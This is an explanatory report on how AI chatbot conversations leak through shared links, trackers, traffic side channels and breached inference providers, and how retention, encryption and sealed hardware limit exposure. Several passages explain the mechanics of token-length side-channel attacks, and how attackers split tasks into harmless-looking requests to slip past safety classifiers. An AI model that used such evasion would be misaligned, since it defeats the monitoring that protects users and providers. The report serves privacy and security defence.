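Someone who finds their own shared chat in a search engine should save a copy and note its address before deleting the link, in case they need evidence later. ChatGPT lists shared links under "Data controls" in its settings, where users can delete them one at a time or all at once. Deleting the conversation also removes its link, but OpenAI warns that locking a chat does not. If a recipient has already continued the conversation in their own account, that copy remains.

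Deleting the link also makes it easier to get search results updated or removed. Google's Refresh Outdated Content tool lets people request an update to a result, but only when the page is gone or has changed significantly. If the page still shows the information, Google will remove the result only under certain conditions or for legal reasons. Other search engines may still list the page, and each requires a separate request.

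Copies elsewhere are harder to remove. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that people had archived and circulated copies of the Claude chats before the search results disappeared. Nobody can recall a copy saved on a stranger's computer. A person can ask the Internet Archive to remove its copy, although Graham's statement was about requests from OpenAI, which could cover all the shared chats at once.

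The most useful step is often to make the exposed information worthless. People can change an exposed password everywhere they have used it, revoke an API key, have their bank replace a card, or move cryptocurrency to a new wallet. They should do this at once rather than wait for proof of misuse, because it takes little effort and a thief may act first. Someone whose chat revealed a medical history or an affair can't change that information and can only prepare for someone to bring it up, perhaps in a phishing message that quotes details from the chat.

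Users have even less control after a leak from open storage. They can delete their old chats from the service to limit what a future leak could expose, but the company may keep the data longer under its retention rules or a court order. They can also ask the company what data it held about them, and in Europe it generally has to answer.

*Public AI App Data Exposure* (Jungco, 2026) recommends that a firm whose data has leaked through a public AI app verify the exposure, preserve evidence, contain the risk and assess whether it has to notify anyone. The order matters because an employee who deletes a chat in a panic may destroy the only record of what it contained. The firm also needs to know how long the data was exposed and whether the AI company has records of who accessed it. Without those records, the firm may have to assume that someone copied everything.

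A firm may have legal duties after a leak even when someone else was at fault. If the sex doll manufacturer has customers in Europe, for example, data protection law would normally make it responsible for their data even while 302.ai handled it on the manufacturer's behalf. The manufacturer would usually have 72 hours from learning of the leak to tell the regulator, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk was high, it would also have to tell the customers, most of whom would have no other way to find out.

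## Who can read a conversation on its way to the model?

A chat can leak before any company stores it. When a tenant asks a chatbot about an eviction notice, the question travels from the browser over several networks to the provider, and some services pass it to other companies before it reaches a model. Encryption hides the text from the networks, but the browser and every company that handles the request process it in readable form.

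### Browser extensions

A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to the browser, such as an ad blocker or a grammar checker. Many extensions need permission to read the pages a user visits. A grammar checker, for example, has to read the text it corrects. With that permission, an extension can copy questions and replies from ChatGPT's page and send them to its developer. The extension reads the page after the browser has decrypted it, so it doesn't need the user's password or session token.

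The extension may have been harmless when the user installed it. Browsers update extensions automatically, so a developer can add the copying later or sell the extension to someone who will.

*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2027) cites a report of malicious extensions that copied conversations from 10 AI platforms. It also cites an audit of nine extensions with built-in generative AI, which found that such extensions can send out sensitive page content, including what users type into forms. It can be hard to tell a legitimate extension from a malicious one from the outside, because a legitimate AI assistant that summarises web pages also has to send their text to a server.

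Users can reduce the risk by deleting extensions they no longer need and by using chatbots in a separate browser profile with none installed.

### Trackers on the chatbot's own page

A chatbot's website can pass conversations to outsiders. Many chatbot sites, like most commercial sites, contain trackers, which are scripts from other companies that count visitors, measure whether adverts work or record how people use a page. The site's operator chooses to add these scripts, and they run in the user's browser with access to the page.

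A tracker usually reports the title and address of the page. On a shop's website, a title such as "Electric kettles" shows only that someone looked at kettles. But a chatbot titles each conversation based on what the user asked, and many chatbot sites also use that as the page title. If the tenant's page is titled "Answering an eviction notice", the same tracker sends its owner a summary of the tenant's legal problem.

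Bekos and colleagues looked for such leaks on 42 chatbot services between 6 and 20 May 2026. On the general-purpose services, they signed up, asked about the weather in a city, asked for a dentist in a new chat and switched between the two chats. On services for education, health and law, they asked one general question and one sensitive question, for example about immigration status. They recorded what the browser sent and searched it for their prompts and the chat titles the services had generated.

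Altogether, 21 services sent conversation titles to trackers and nine sent the user's exact words.

| | 25 general-purpose services | 17 specialist services |
|---|---|---|
| Sent conversation titles to a tracker | 13 | 8 |
| Sent the exact prompt | 4 | 5 |
| Leaked conversation text and also sent the user's email address | 11 | 8 |
| Sent both to the same company | 8 | 7 |
| Share of the browser's requests that went to trackers | 22% | 39.7% |

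The specialist column seems to count iAsk's leaks twice. The company's study tool and its companion mode for emotional support appear separately among the leaking services, but iAsk is counted only once in the total of 17. If iAsk is counted once throughout, 20 services leaked titles and eight leaked prompts, still about half and a fifth of the sample.

The companion mode was the only health chatbot in the results that leaked a conversation. It passed on the exact text of a test message about anxiety and poor sleep. The legal assistant AI Lawyer sent the conversation title and the user's email address together in requests to Meta and to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

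You.com instead exposed prompts by putting them in the page's web address, which trackers also collect. Each time a user submitted a prompt, the browser sent Google an average of 92 requests containing it, though a single request would have revealed just as much.

More than 70% of the tracker requests from the general-purpose services went to Google, Microsoft, ByteDance and Meta. These companies may therefore be able to follow the same person from one chatbot to another.

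An email address lets a tracking company link a conversation to a named person instead of an anonymous browser. Writesonic and You.com sent the address and the conversation in the same request. Four other general-purpose services sent them separately but with a shared identifier, such as a cookie. For Kimi and PolyBuzz, the researchers found no shared identifier, so a company receiving both would have to match them by other clues, such as the user's IP address.

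Most of the education and legal services that sent an email address hashed it first, turning it into a fixed string of characters that does not show the address. This is weak protection because an advertising company that already has the address can hash its own copy and check whether the two strings match.

To find out when the text leaked, Bekos and colleagues retested nine of the general-purpose services in a modified browser that logged what each script did. Six leaked text as soon as the user submitted a prompt. All nine leaked a title when the user went back to an earlier chat, because by then the title existed and the tracker counted the switch as a new page view. A test that only submitted one prompt would miss some of these leaks. Microsoft's Clarity lets a site's operator replay a visitor's session. On ZenoChat and Writesonic, it copied the prompt from the text box before the service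 had written a title.

ChatGPT and Grok were among the 13 general-purpose services that leaked conversation titles in May. ChatGPT sent email addresses to Google and titles to Meta, while Grok sent titles to Google. The researchers confirmed that both services have since removed the trackers responsible. TheLawGPT, a legal chatbot, changed its tracker's settings after the researchers reported the leak. Operators can therefore fix these leaks fairly easily if they choose to.

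Many operators may not have known that advertising or analytics trackers on their pages were collecting conversation text. Bekos and colleagues found such trackers on several services whose privacy notices say they don't sell or share data for targeted advertising. The researchers suggest that operators install these tools as they would on any website, without considering what a page title contains. People have filed class-action complaints against OpenAI and Perplexity over trackers. Perplexity was not among the leaking services in May, though it may have used different trackers at other times.

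The study covers only free accounts in a web browser, tested from the eastern United States with all tracking accepted, so it doesn't show what happens in a mobile app, in Europe or when a user refuses tracking. The researchers left out data that a chatbot sends to its own parent company, so anything Gemini sends to Google's trackers would not count as a leak. They searched for whole prompts and titles, so they would have missed a tracker that sent only part of one or scrambled it. They also couldn't see what happened to the text after it arrived. Google and Meta may have used it for advertising or only stored it.

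Blocking the scripts would have prevented these leaks. Some browsers block many trackers by default, but people often use an extension for this. A blocking extension can usually read the page too, so it makes sense to choose a well-known one.

### What encryption leaves visible

The tenant's question travels from the browser over networks that belong to other people, such as a café's Wi-Fi and an internet provider's cables. The browser encrypts the question, so the people who run these networks can't read it.

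In a man-in-the-middle attack, someone gets between the browser and the chatbot, poses as each to the other, and reads everything that passes. To avoid setting off a browser warning, the attacker needs a certificate that the browser trusts. A certificate is a digital document that proves a server belongs to a web address. A stranger on a café's Wi-Fi normally can't get one for chatgpt.com, so the attack works only if the user ignores the warning.

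An employer can add its own certificate to the browser's trusted list on the computers it manages, which lets its software decrypt and read employees' chats. Many companies add one to scan traffic for malware or leaked documents. Malware with enough control over a computer can add a certificate too.

Someone who can't decrypt the traffic can still see which service the tenant is using and the size and timing of each packet, the unit in which networks carry data. This is called a side channel because the information comes from how the system works, not from the text. It reveals more about chatbots than about most websites because many chatbots send a reply as the model writes it, sometimes one token at a time. Encryption hides the letters in a token but usually not how many there are.

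Suppose ChatGPT's reply begins "Your landlord must give you notice". Each packet carries one token and 100 bytes of other data, and each token after the first includes the space before it.

| Token | Your | landlord | must | give | you | notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Packet size in bytes | 104 | 109 | 105 | 105 | 104 | 107 |

An eavesdropper who knows about the 100 bytes can subtract them and recover the lengths 4, 9, 5, 5, 4 and 7. Few sensible sentences fit this pattern, although "Your employer must give you notice" also does. Later words narrow the choice. For example, "eviction" has eight letters and "dismissal" has nine. The eavesdropper can train a language model to guess the text from the lengths, which works best on the stock phrases that chatbots often use to open a reply.

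Researchers demonstrated this attack in 2024 on ChatGPT and other services. They accurately reconstructed 29% of the replies and worked out the topic of 55%. The attack recovers only the reply, but a reply often repeats much of the user's question.

In 2025 Microsoft described an attack called Whisper Leak, in which an eavesdropper trains a classifier to recognise one chosen topic from the sizes and timing of the packets. The attack doesn't need the length of each token, so it can work even when the service sends several tokens together.

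Rare topics are hard to pick out of ordinary traffic. If one conversation in 10,000 is about the chosen topic, and the classifier catches it but wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise about 100 false alarms for one correct match. In Microsoft's tests, the classifier could avoid false alarms on many models, but only by missing at least half of the conversations it was looking for. That might still be enough for a government that wants to find a few people asking about a banned subject.

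Researchers demonstrated both attacks in the laboratory, and neither experiment could show whether anyone has spied on real users this way. Such spying would be very hard to detect because the eavesdropper only has to watch the traffic.

A service can hide the length of each token by padding it with meaningless data. If ChatGPT padded every token in the example to 32 bytes, all six packets would be 132 bytes long, and the total would rise 25%, from 634 bytes to 792. For a reply of 500 tokens, the padding would add about 13 kilobytes, which is less than a small image. An eavesdropper could still count the packets and time them.

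Another defence is batching, in which the service sends several tokens in one packet. Sending all six tokens together would take a single packet of 134 bytes, so batching also reduces the amount of data. Batching delays the text, but a model that writes 50 tokens a second produces six in 0.12 seconds, a delay few readers would notice. Waiting until a 500-token reply was complete would hide much more, but the user would see nothing for 10 seconds. OpenAI and Microsoft have chosen to pad replies with filler of random length as they send them, which makes the attacks less accurate but does not rule them out.

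### Companies between the user and the model

Someone who uses ChatGPT on OpenAI's website sends the conversation directly to the company that made the model. Many other apps send requests to an aggregator, which passes them to an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own servers. Each company decrypts the request and encrypts it again for the next, so it can read the conversation just as a man-in-the-middle attacker could. Unlike with an attacker, the user or the app's developer has chosen to send it the text.

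OpenRouter is a well-known aggregator. *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (Rašić, 2026) reports that the service offers more than 600 models through over 80 providers and can pick the cheapest or fastest provider for each request. An app's developer may therefore not know which company will handle a particular message, and its users probably haven't heard of OpenRouter.

*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that the chain can be longer than it looks, because a provider may forward the request to another company. Each company along the route can read the whole prompt and reply, and any of them could leave stored chats open to the public, as the aggregator 302.ai did.

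Unofficial services, such as the transfer stations that resell stolen access, carry the same risk with less accountability. In June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned developers about grey-market platforms that relay requests to foreign models, because of concerns about privacy breaches and the illegal sale of data (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*).

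### Two million prompts with fake secrets

An outsider can't inspect an inference provider's servers, but can send a secret through them and see whether anyone uses it. The industrial security company Dragos did this between July and November 2026 by putting secrets called canary tokens in two million prompts. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), by Dragos's chief research officer, reports three breached providers, stolen prompts and companies that ignored zero data retention settings. Zero data retention is a promise not to store a prompt or reply after answering.

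KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes prompts that each contained unique web links and fake secrets, including keys to accounts on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The keys worked, but the accounts were empty and recorded every attempt to use the keys. Because each secret appeared in only one prompt, Dragos could trace an attempt to the prompt, model, route and privacy setting. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, adds that some prompts contained passwords and server names.

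Dragos also tried to map the routes. It included the address of an image on its own server in its requests, so any system that fetched the image revealed its location. It also sent slightly faulty requests, because aggregators often pass on the error message from the company behind them. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

The most serious finding was that intruders were stealing data from at least three inference providers. The earliest theft dated from mid-July, and none of the three companies knew until Dragos told them.

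In the largest case, the intruders took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. The intruders tested some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for more secrets and tried to create users to get back in later. They also tried to enable Amazon's language models, as LLMjackers do. One intruder seems to have broken into two providers, since someone used secrets from both at almost the same time from a single rented server.

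The use of these keys is strong evidence of theft. Nobody could have guessed them or found them on an ordinary website, and legitimate software has no reason to log in to a stranger's cloud account with a key from a prompt. The October pattern also makes a leak from Dragos unlikely. A thief inside Dragos's systems would probably have had keys from many periods and providers, not every key that one provider received in a few short windows.

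Dragos said the intruders almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because the providers were handling them alongside the test prompts (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). Nobody has published the number of customers affected or the contents of their prompts.

In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests had a zero data retention setting. The setting could not have stopped the theft, because a provider has to receive a prompt before deleting it. In the October case, some stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the intruder was copying requests as they arrived. This fits the evidence well, but the provider has not publicly confirmed it.

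Resellers can read prompts without breaking in. On one marketplace for access to models, they offered the lowest price, switched on request logging and collected the prompts. Some appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One person in France tried to log in to Dragos's test servers by manually entering the passwords from two prompts. Dragos also found an aggregator sending some requests to this marketplace without telling its customers. The aggregator's operator said it had stopped.

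Canary tokens detect only readers who act on them. A thief who wanted medical details or business plans could read a prompt, ignore the key and leave no trace, so Dragos's results are a minimum. The results also don't show how common such theft is across the industry. Dragos has not named the three breached providers, which makes its findings harder for others to check.

### OpenRouter's response

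OpenRouter acted three days after Dragos published its findings. The company says in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it removed three providers from its service and withdrew zero data retention status from 125 endpoints, each one provider's access point for one model. Dragos had flagged some of them, and OpenRouter removed others as a precaution. It says the tests showed no breach of its own systems and that it has notified all potentially affected customers.

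The three providers that OpenRouter removed may not be the three that intruders had breached. Neither company has named them. OpenRouter links to security notices from the providers Novita, Phala and Together, but a notice doesn't show that a provider belongs to either group. Novita's notice is about requests for MiniMax's models, while Together's is about prompts that leaked in June and July 2026. Dragos had not started its tests in June, so they couldn't have detected the June leaks as they happened.

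Rašić argues that this "was no security breach" and that the system worked as designed, except that some providers broke their promises. That fairly describes the resellers and the ignored privacy settings, but not the intrusions at three providers. Rašić's advice to choose specific providers instead of letting the aggregator pick is sound in either case.

OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's tests so it can run them regularly, and it requires a provider to pass checks before an endpoint regains its status. Regular testing should catch careless providers and thieves who quickly use the keys they steal. Someone who knows the tests exist can avoid detection by reading prompts without using the links or keys.

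By default, OpenRouter may send a request to a provider that stores data, but developers can exclude those providers or allow only endpoints with zero data retention status. Turning off training in the account settings is not enough to prevent storage, because a provider that never trains on prompts may still keep them.

### MiniMax's explanation

Dragos also found that a Chinese AI lab's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. They opened the links in about two-thirds of the requests marked as zero data retention or "no data collection". They also opened links when Dragos sent prompts through American companies that resell the lab's models.

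Dragos's report didn't name the lab, but Reuters later reported that Dragos had identified it as MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026) dates the Reuters report to 26 November and says unidentified parties had opened the confidential links.

*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* recounts the explanation MiniMax had given two days earlier. MiniMax said its security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, saved them in a security log and automatically opened some of them. It has since turned this off on the routes it has confirmed and has deleted the links from the log. It said that, apart from the opened links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or replies had reached third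 parties.

This explanation is plausible for much of what Dragos saw, since security software often opens links to check for malicious sites. Dragos also recorded large American providers returning to fetch links after a request. An opened link is therefore much weaker evidence of theft than a login with a stolen key.

OpenRouter warned its users that some test links had been opened 40 to 130 hours after the prompts were sent (송, 2026, *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*). This delay is harder to explain as routine scanning. A scanner that protects a live service would normally check a link straight away, although a system that works through a log in batches could take days.

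According to KBY Technologies, someone also posted one of the secret links in a chat on Feishu, a workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. Within two minutes, three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have found the rest in a stored record.

A saved list of links would be enough to explain this, though KBY Technologies takes it as proof that the full prompt was stored. Staff investigating Dragos's complaint could have searched the security log for those eight characters, found the whole link and shared it with colleagues. That would fit MiniMax's explanation, but it would also mean that part of a prompt was still stored weeks after Dragos sent it.

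Even by MiniMax's own account, its systems stored links from requests that customers had marked as zero data retention. A link can itself be a secret, like the address of a shared chat, and a scanner that opens it also downloads the content it leads to.

Dragos could see who opened its links but not what else MiniMax kept. MiniMax can check its own records, but it has an interest in the result and reported only on the requests it examined. An independent audit would best settle the question.

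Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, has told customers to treat any secret they sent to three of those models as exposed. It advises them to search their prompts and replies for keys, passwords and private links and to revoke any they find. Dragos considers it safest to send sensitive material directly to the company that provides the service rather than through an aggregator or reseller. Fewer companies can then read the conversation, but the provider can still suffer a breach or share the data.

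## Can a chatbot be run so that there is less to steal?

A company that stores fewer conversations has fewer to lose, however an intruder gets in. The number in storage depends on how quickly the user adds conversations and how long the company keeps them:

conversations in storage = conversations per week × weeks kept.

If the tenant with the eviction notice starts 10 conversations a week, a service that keeps everything will hold 1,040 of them after two years. It will hold 780 with an 18-month storage limit, about 43 with a 30-day limit, and about four with a 72-hour limit. A short limit helps against someone who breaks in once and copies the database, but it does little against an intruder who stays for months and copies each conversation as it arrives.

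Other designs leave the conversation where it is but make it unreadable to some of the people who might get hold of it.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep

The table gives the three companies' published rules. Those for Claude date from June and July 2026.

| | How long saved chats last | Training on chats | What the company may keep longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Until the user deletes them, plus up to 30 days | If the user's settings allow it | Chats it needs for security or legal reasons |
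| Claude, personal | Until the user deletes them, plus up to 30 days | If the user's settings allow it | Flagged chats for 2 years, training copies for 5 |
| Gemini, personal | 18 months, unless the user changes the limit | If the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Chats that reviewers have read, for 3 years |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | As long as administrators choose | Not by default | Chats it needs for legal reasons |
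| Claude for organisations | Until the user deletes them, plus up to 30 days | Only with permission | Flagged chats for 2 years |
| Gemini app for organisations | Up to 36 months, as administrators choose | Only with permission | Users' feedback for 18 months |

Deleting a chat removes it from the user's view at once, so someone who later steals the login can't read it. The provider takes longer to delete its copy, and related copies may survive. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a file that ChatGPT saved separately stays in the account after the user deletes the conversation it came from. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that a deleted chat won't go into future training, but models already trained on it don't change. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, told ABC News (*AI chatbots and privacy*, 2026) that outsiders can't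 tell what data the companies remove before training.

Google is the most open about human review. Its reviewers, some of whom work for contractors, read some personal Gemini chats to judge and improve the replies. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* warns people not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to a contractor, but the text may still identify the person. Google can keep a reviewed chat for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. It promises organisations that human reviewers won't read their chats without permission.

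A temporary chat never enters the chat history, so a thief who gets into the account later won't find it there. Google keeps a copy for 72 hours and OpenAI for up to 30 days. Neither company trains on these chats, though Google's staff may read them to deal with abuse. The user can't reopen the conversation after closing it. King recommends temporary chats, and they are probably the easiest way for most people to keep less in their history for a thief to find.

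Temporary chats are less private than the name suggests. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that a personalised temporary chat can draw on existing memories, so old details may appear in a new reply. The user can switch this off, but only before sending the first message. If a custom GPT passes data to an outside service, that service may keep it for longer than 30 days. Employers with ChatGPT Enterprise can retrieve temporary chats through a compliance tool for 30 days.

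### When a deletion policy isn't enough

A provider's policy does not cover copies of chats on the user's phone or laptop. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report on a dozen recent legal cases in which chatbot conversations appeared in court records. In many of these cases, investigators got the transcripts from people's devices, not from the AI companies.

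A court can also override a company's deletion policy. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in 2025 it and other plaintiffs got a court order requiring OpenAI to keep users' conversations indefinitely, even those users had deleted. If ChatGPT had reproduced the newspaper's articles, the evidence would be in its replies, and routine deletion would destroy it. OpenAI called the demand an overreach, asked the magistrate judge to reconsider and appealed to a district judge.

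According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to most API customers. ChatGPT Enterprise and the education version were exempt. API customers with zero data retention were also exempt, because OpenAI had no stored data of theirs to preserve.

OpenAI's obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. The Times still wanted some of the data from April to September, so OpenAI kept a limited set in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would not give this data to the Times or the court "at this time". If someone deleted a chat that May and expected it to be gone by June, OpenAI may have kept a copy for much longer.

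A company can also go bankrupt and sell its users' conversations along with its other assets. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, went bankrupt in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that 42 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to block the sale of its platform. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm and eating disorders with "therapist" characters. The buyer would also get IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged.

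The states objected that the proposed contract did not require the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. The policy had stated, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, also found no privacy limits on the buyer in the deal, then worth $10 million. The court ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), which cites North Carolina's attorney general.

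On 2 December the same bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, won the platform with an offer of more than $32 million. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that user data will move with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts and chat histories. Under-18s' accounts and data will not be transferred. The court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

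Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer, because the new owner will continue to run the service. That is a real difference from selling the chats to an advertising company, but adult users' conversations will still be held by a company they didn't choose. The buyer said in a press release that it will maintain Character.AI's privacy standards, a promise that would mean more as a condition of the sale. The states criticized the earlier bid, and the final terms may be stricter.

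### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the provider stores nothing from a request once it has answered, so a later thief, court or new owner has no data to obtain from it. The customer still has to trust the provider to keep that promise and to protect requests as they arrive, and Dragos's tests found failures in both.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises zero data retention to eligible API customers, who need OpenAI's approval. People using ordinary ChatGPT accounts can't choose it. Without zero data retention, OpenAI and Anthropic normally keep API prompts and replies for up to 30 days.

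Some data stays in storage even for approved customers. OpenAI's developer documentation lists features that need storage to work, such as uploaded files and saved conversations, which keep data until the customer deletes it. OpenAI may also leave encrypted data from the model's calculations on its machines for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated prompts. It keeps images that appear to show child sexual abuse for manual review, because the law requires it to report them.

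### Should providers keep logs to catch misuse?

In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention on its most capable models and began keeping prompts and replies for 30 days. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. A jailbreaker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, and a state-sponsored spying campaign may look like ordinary work in any single exchange.

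Suppose a classifier flags 1% of an ordinary user's messages and 5% of an attacker's. One flag is weak evidence of an attack, but over 400 messages the ordinary user would collect about four flags and the attacker about 20, which is a clear difference. A system that keeps no record of requests after answering them could not detect it.

In this example, the provider could store the number of flags and delete the text. Counting flags fails when an attacker splits a task into requests that each look harmless, as Anthropic's testers did with Fable 5.1, because there may be no flags. To find such an attack, a system has to compare what the requests were about. The strongest reason to keep text is therefore to catch the most skilled attackers.

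Anthropic also says logs protect its customers. A thief using a company's stolen API key may send requests that look very different from the company's own, but a system can compare them only if it has a record of past traffic.

But logs can also be stolen, and OpenAI says that requiring organisations to let a provider keep them conflicts with many organisations' security obligations or with promises to the people they serve. Anthropic heard the same from its customers, some of whom work under rules that don't allow a reviewer at an AI company to see privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that Anthropic had expected the policy to "be unpopular with customers".

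Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented OpenAI and Anthropic as taking opposite positions on keeping logs in August. They have since moved towards the same compromise, in which logs are kept under the customer's control. In OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, software looks for patterns across a customer's related requests. The content stays on the customer's own systems or, in an option under development, on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with a key that the customer holds. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of any problem, which it uses to decide whether to act.

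In Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can keep the logs in their cloud account, and the alerts go to their staff. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says no Anthropic employee has to review the content. Customers who store the logs pay their cloud company for the space. They also need people to handle the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A bank already has such a team, but a six-person start-up probably doesn't.

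This compromise moves the data but doesn't eliminate it, so a thief who steals the customer's cloud credentials may be able to read the logs. Letting customers review their own alerts also works badly if the reviewer is the person misusing the model, although Anthropic's live classifiers still check every request.

The remaining differences between the companies are smaller than their announcements suggest. OpenAI may withdraw zero data retention from particular customers, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read flagged content. Anthropic's *Covered Models* offers some customers zero data retention on Fable 5.2 until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready. Both companies offer their strongest privacy only to organisations, and the tenant's personal account has neither option.

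### A history that only the user can unlock

A provider can store a user's chat history without being able to read it. The user's device creates a key and encrypts each conversation before uploading it, so the provider holds only scrambled text. Proton's chatbot Lumo, released in 2025, protects saved chats this way. If 302.ai had done the same, its open storage area would have exposed very little. A court that ordered the provider to hand over saved chats, or a company that bought the provider, would also get scrambled text.

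The weak point is that the model needs readable text. When a user continues an old conversation, their device has to decrypt the earlier turns and send them back to the provider, which puts them in the model's context window unencrypted. The user therefore has to trust the provider not to keep a readable copy. They also have to trust the provider's app, since an altered version could send out the decryption key.

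The drawbacks are mostly lost features. The provider can't search the history on its servers or build a memory from it in the background. Someone who loses every copy of the key loses the history, and customer support can't recover it. In Google's office software, for example, organisations can encrypt documents so that no Google system or employee can open them, but then Gemini can't use those documents either.

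### Sealed hardware

Confidential computing is meant to protect the text while the model is working on it. The processor sets aside a sealed area and encrypts its memory with a key that never leaves the chip. The company that runs the server can start or stop the program inside, but it can't read the program's data.

The user's device must verify that it is connected to such an area before it sends anything. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs that fingerprint with a secret the manufacturer built in. The device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with one the provider has published. If they match, the device encrypts the prompt so that only the software in the sealed area can open it. In 2024, Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, a cloud service based on similar principles.

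This shuts out the provider's staff and an intruder with full control of the rest of the server. Someone copying requests on their way in would get only encrypted text. The user still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the software inside, because a program that writes prompts to an ordinary log would defeat the design. Publishing the code helps only if outsiders check it for such problems. Academic researchers have also extracted secrets from several kinds of sealed hardware by attaching equipment to a server's memory, so the user also relies on the server being physically secure.

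Sealing the hardware slows the system somewhat and makes faults harder to investigate. It also prevents staff from reviewing conversations unless users submit them. Automated monitoring can continue, because a classifier can run inside the sealed area and output only its result. Hidden instructions in a malicious web page can still cause the model to send data out, because the hardware will run the program that sends it.

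### Models on the user's own device

A model that runs on the tenant's laptop doesn't need to send the question anywhere, so no provider holds a copy that a hacker could steal or a court could demand, and an eavesdropper has no traffic to measure. The tenant still has to trust the laptop and the app that runs the model. If the app saves conversations, an infostealer or a police search can find them on the laptop.

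The main drawback of running a chatbot on the user's own device is lower quality, because the model has to fit in the device's memory. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 4 gigabytes, which fits in many laptops' memory. One with a trillion weights would need 500 gigabytes. Memory also limits speed. In a simple design, the device reads every weight once for each token, so a laptop that reads 100 gigabytes a second can write at most 25 tokens a second with the smaller model.

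Nobody can monitor such a model for abuse, but letting the tenant use one adds little risk because attackers can already download open-weight models and remove their refusals.

Assuming each design works as intended, three kinds of intruder would find very different things.

| Design | With the user's stolen login | In the provider's stored data | Among requests as they arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
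| Ordinary saved chats | The whole history | The whole history | New chats |
| Temporary chats | Nothing | Recent chats, for hours or weeks | New chats |
| Zero data retention | Whatever the customer's app saves | Nothing, apart from the exceptions | New chats |
| History under the user's key | Scrambled text, without the key | Scrambled text | New chats |
| Sealed hardware, with no saved history | Nothing | Nothing | Scrambled text |
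| Model on the device | Nothing, unless the app backs up chats online | Nothing | Nothing |

Malware on the user's device would defeat all six, because it can read the screen.

People can also combine a small local model with a large remote one. AINews' *OpenAI Privacy Filter Redacts Personal Data Before AI Processing* describes an open-weight model that finds and masks personal details before the text reaches another AI system. The tenant could use it to remove the landlord's name and the flat's address, then ask a stronger chatbot about the notice. The answer should be nearly as good, since housing law rarely depends on names. But the details of the dispute would remain, and someone who knows the tenant might recognise them.

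## How do the threats rank against one another?

None of these designs stops every threat, so anyone who runs or uses a chatbot has to decide which threats to deal with first. In their September 2025 review, Moia and colleagues rated 52 threats with two standard methods, which often rank threats differently. A jailbreak scores higher than the theft of an API key under one method and lower under the other.

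### Where the list of threats comes from

The researchers searched four academic databases and found 2,217 works, of which 214 were duplicates. They ruled out most of the rest by title and abstract, leaving 436 to read in full. They then dropped 199 as thin or off the subject and set aside 81 that were themselves reviews. They found 42 more works through the remaining 156, for a total of 198.

Of the 52 threats, six arise while a company is building a model or system and 46 arise once it is in use. Moia and colleagues sorted the threats by the main damage they cause. Seventeen expose data (a loss of confidentiality), 28 change how the system behaves (integrity), and seven disrupt it or waste its resources (availability). Moia and colleagues class jailbreaks as attacks on integrity.

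A list drawn from research papers reflects what researchers like to study. More than a dozen entries are ways to jailbreak a model, but none is specifically about storage left open or shared chats appearing in a search engine, even though those exposures have revealed hundreds of thousands of real conversations.

### Key theft in CVSS

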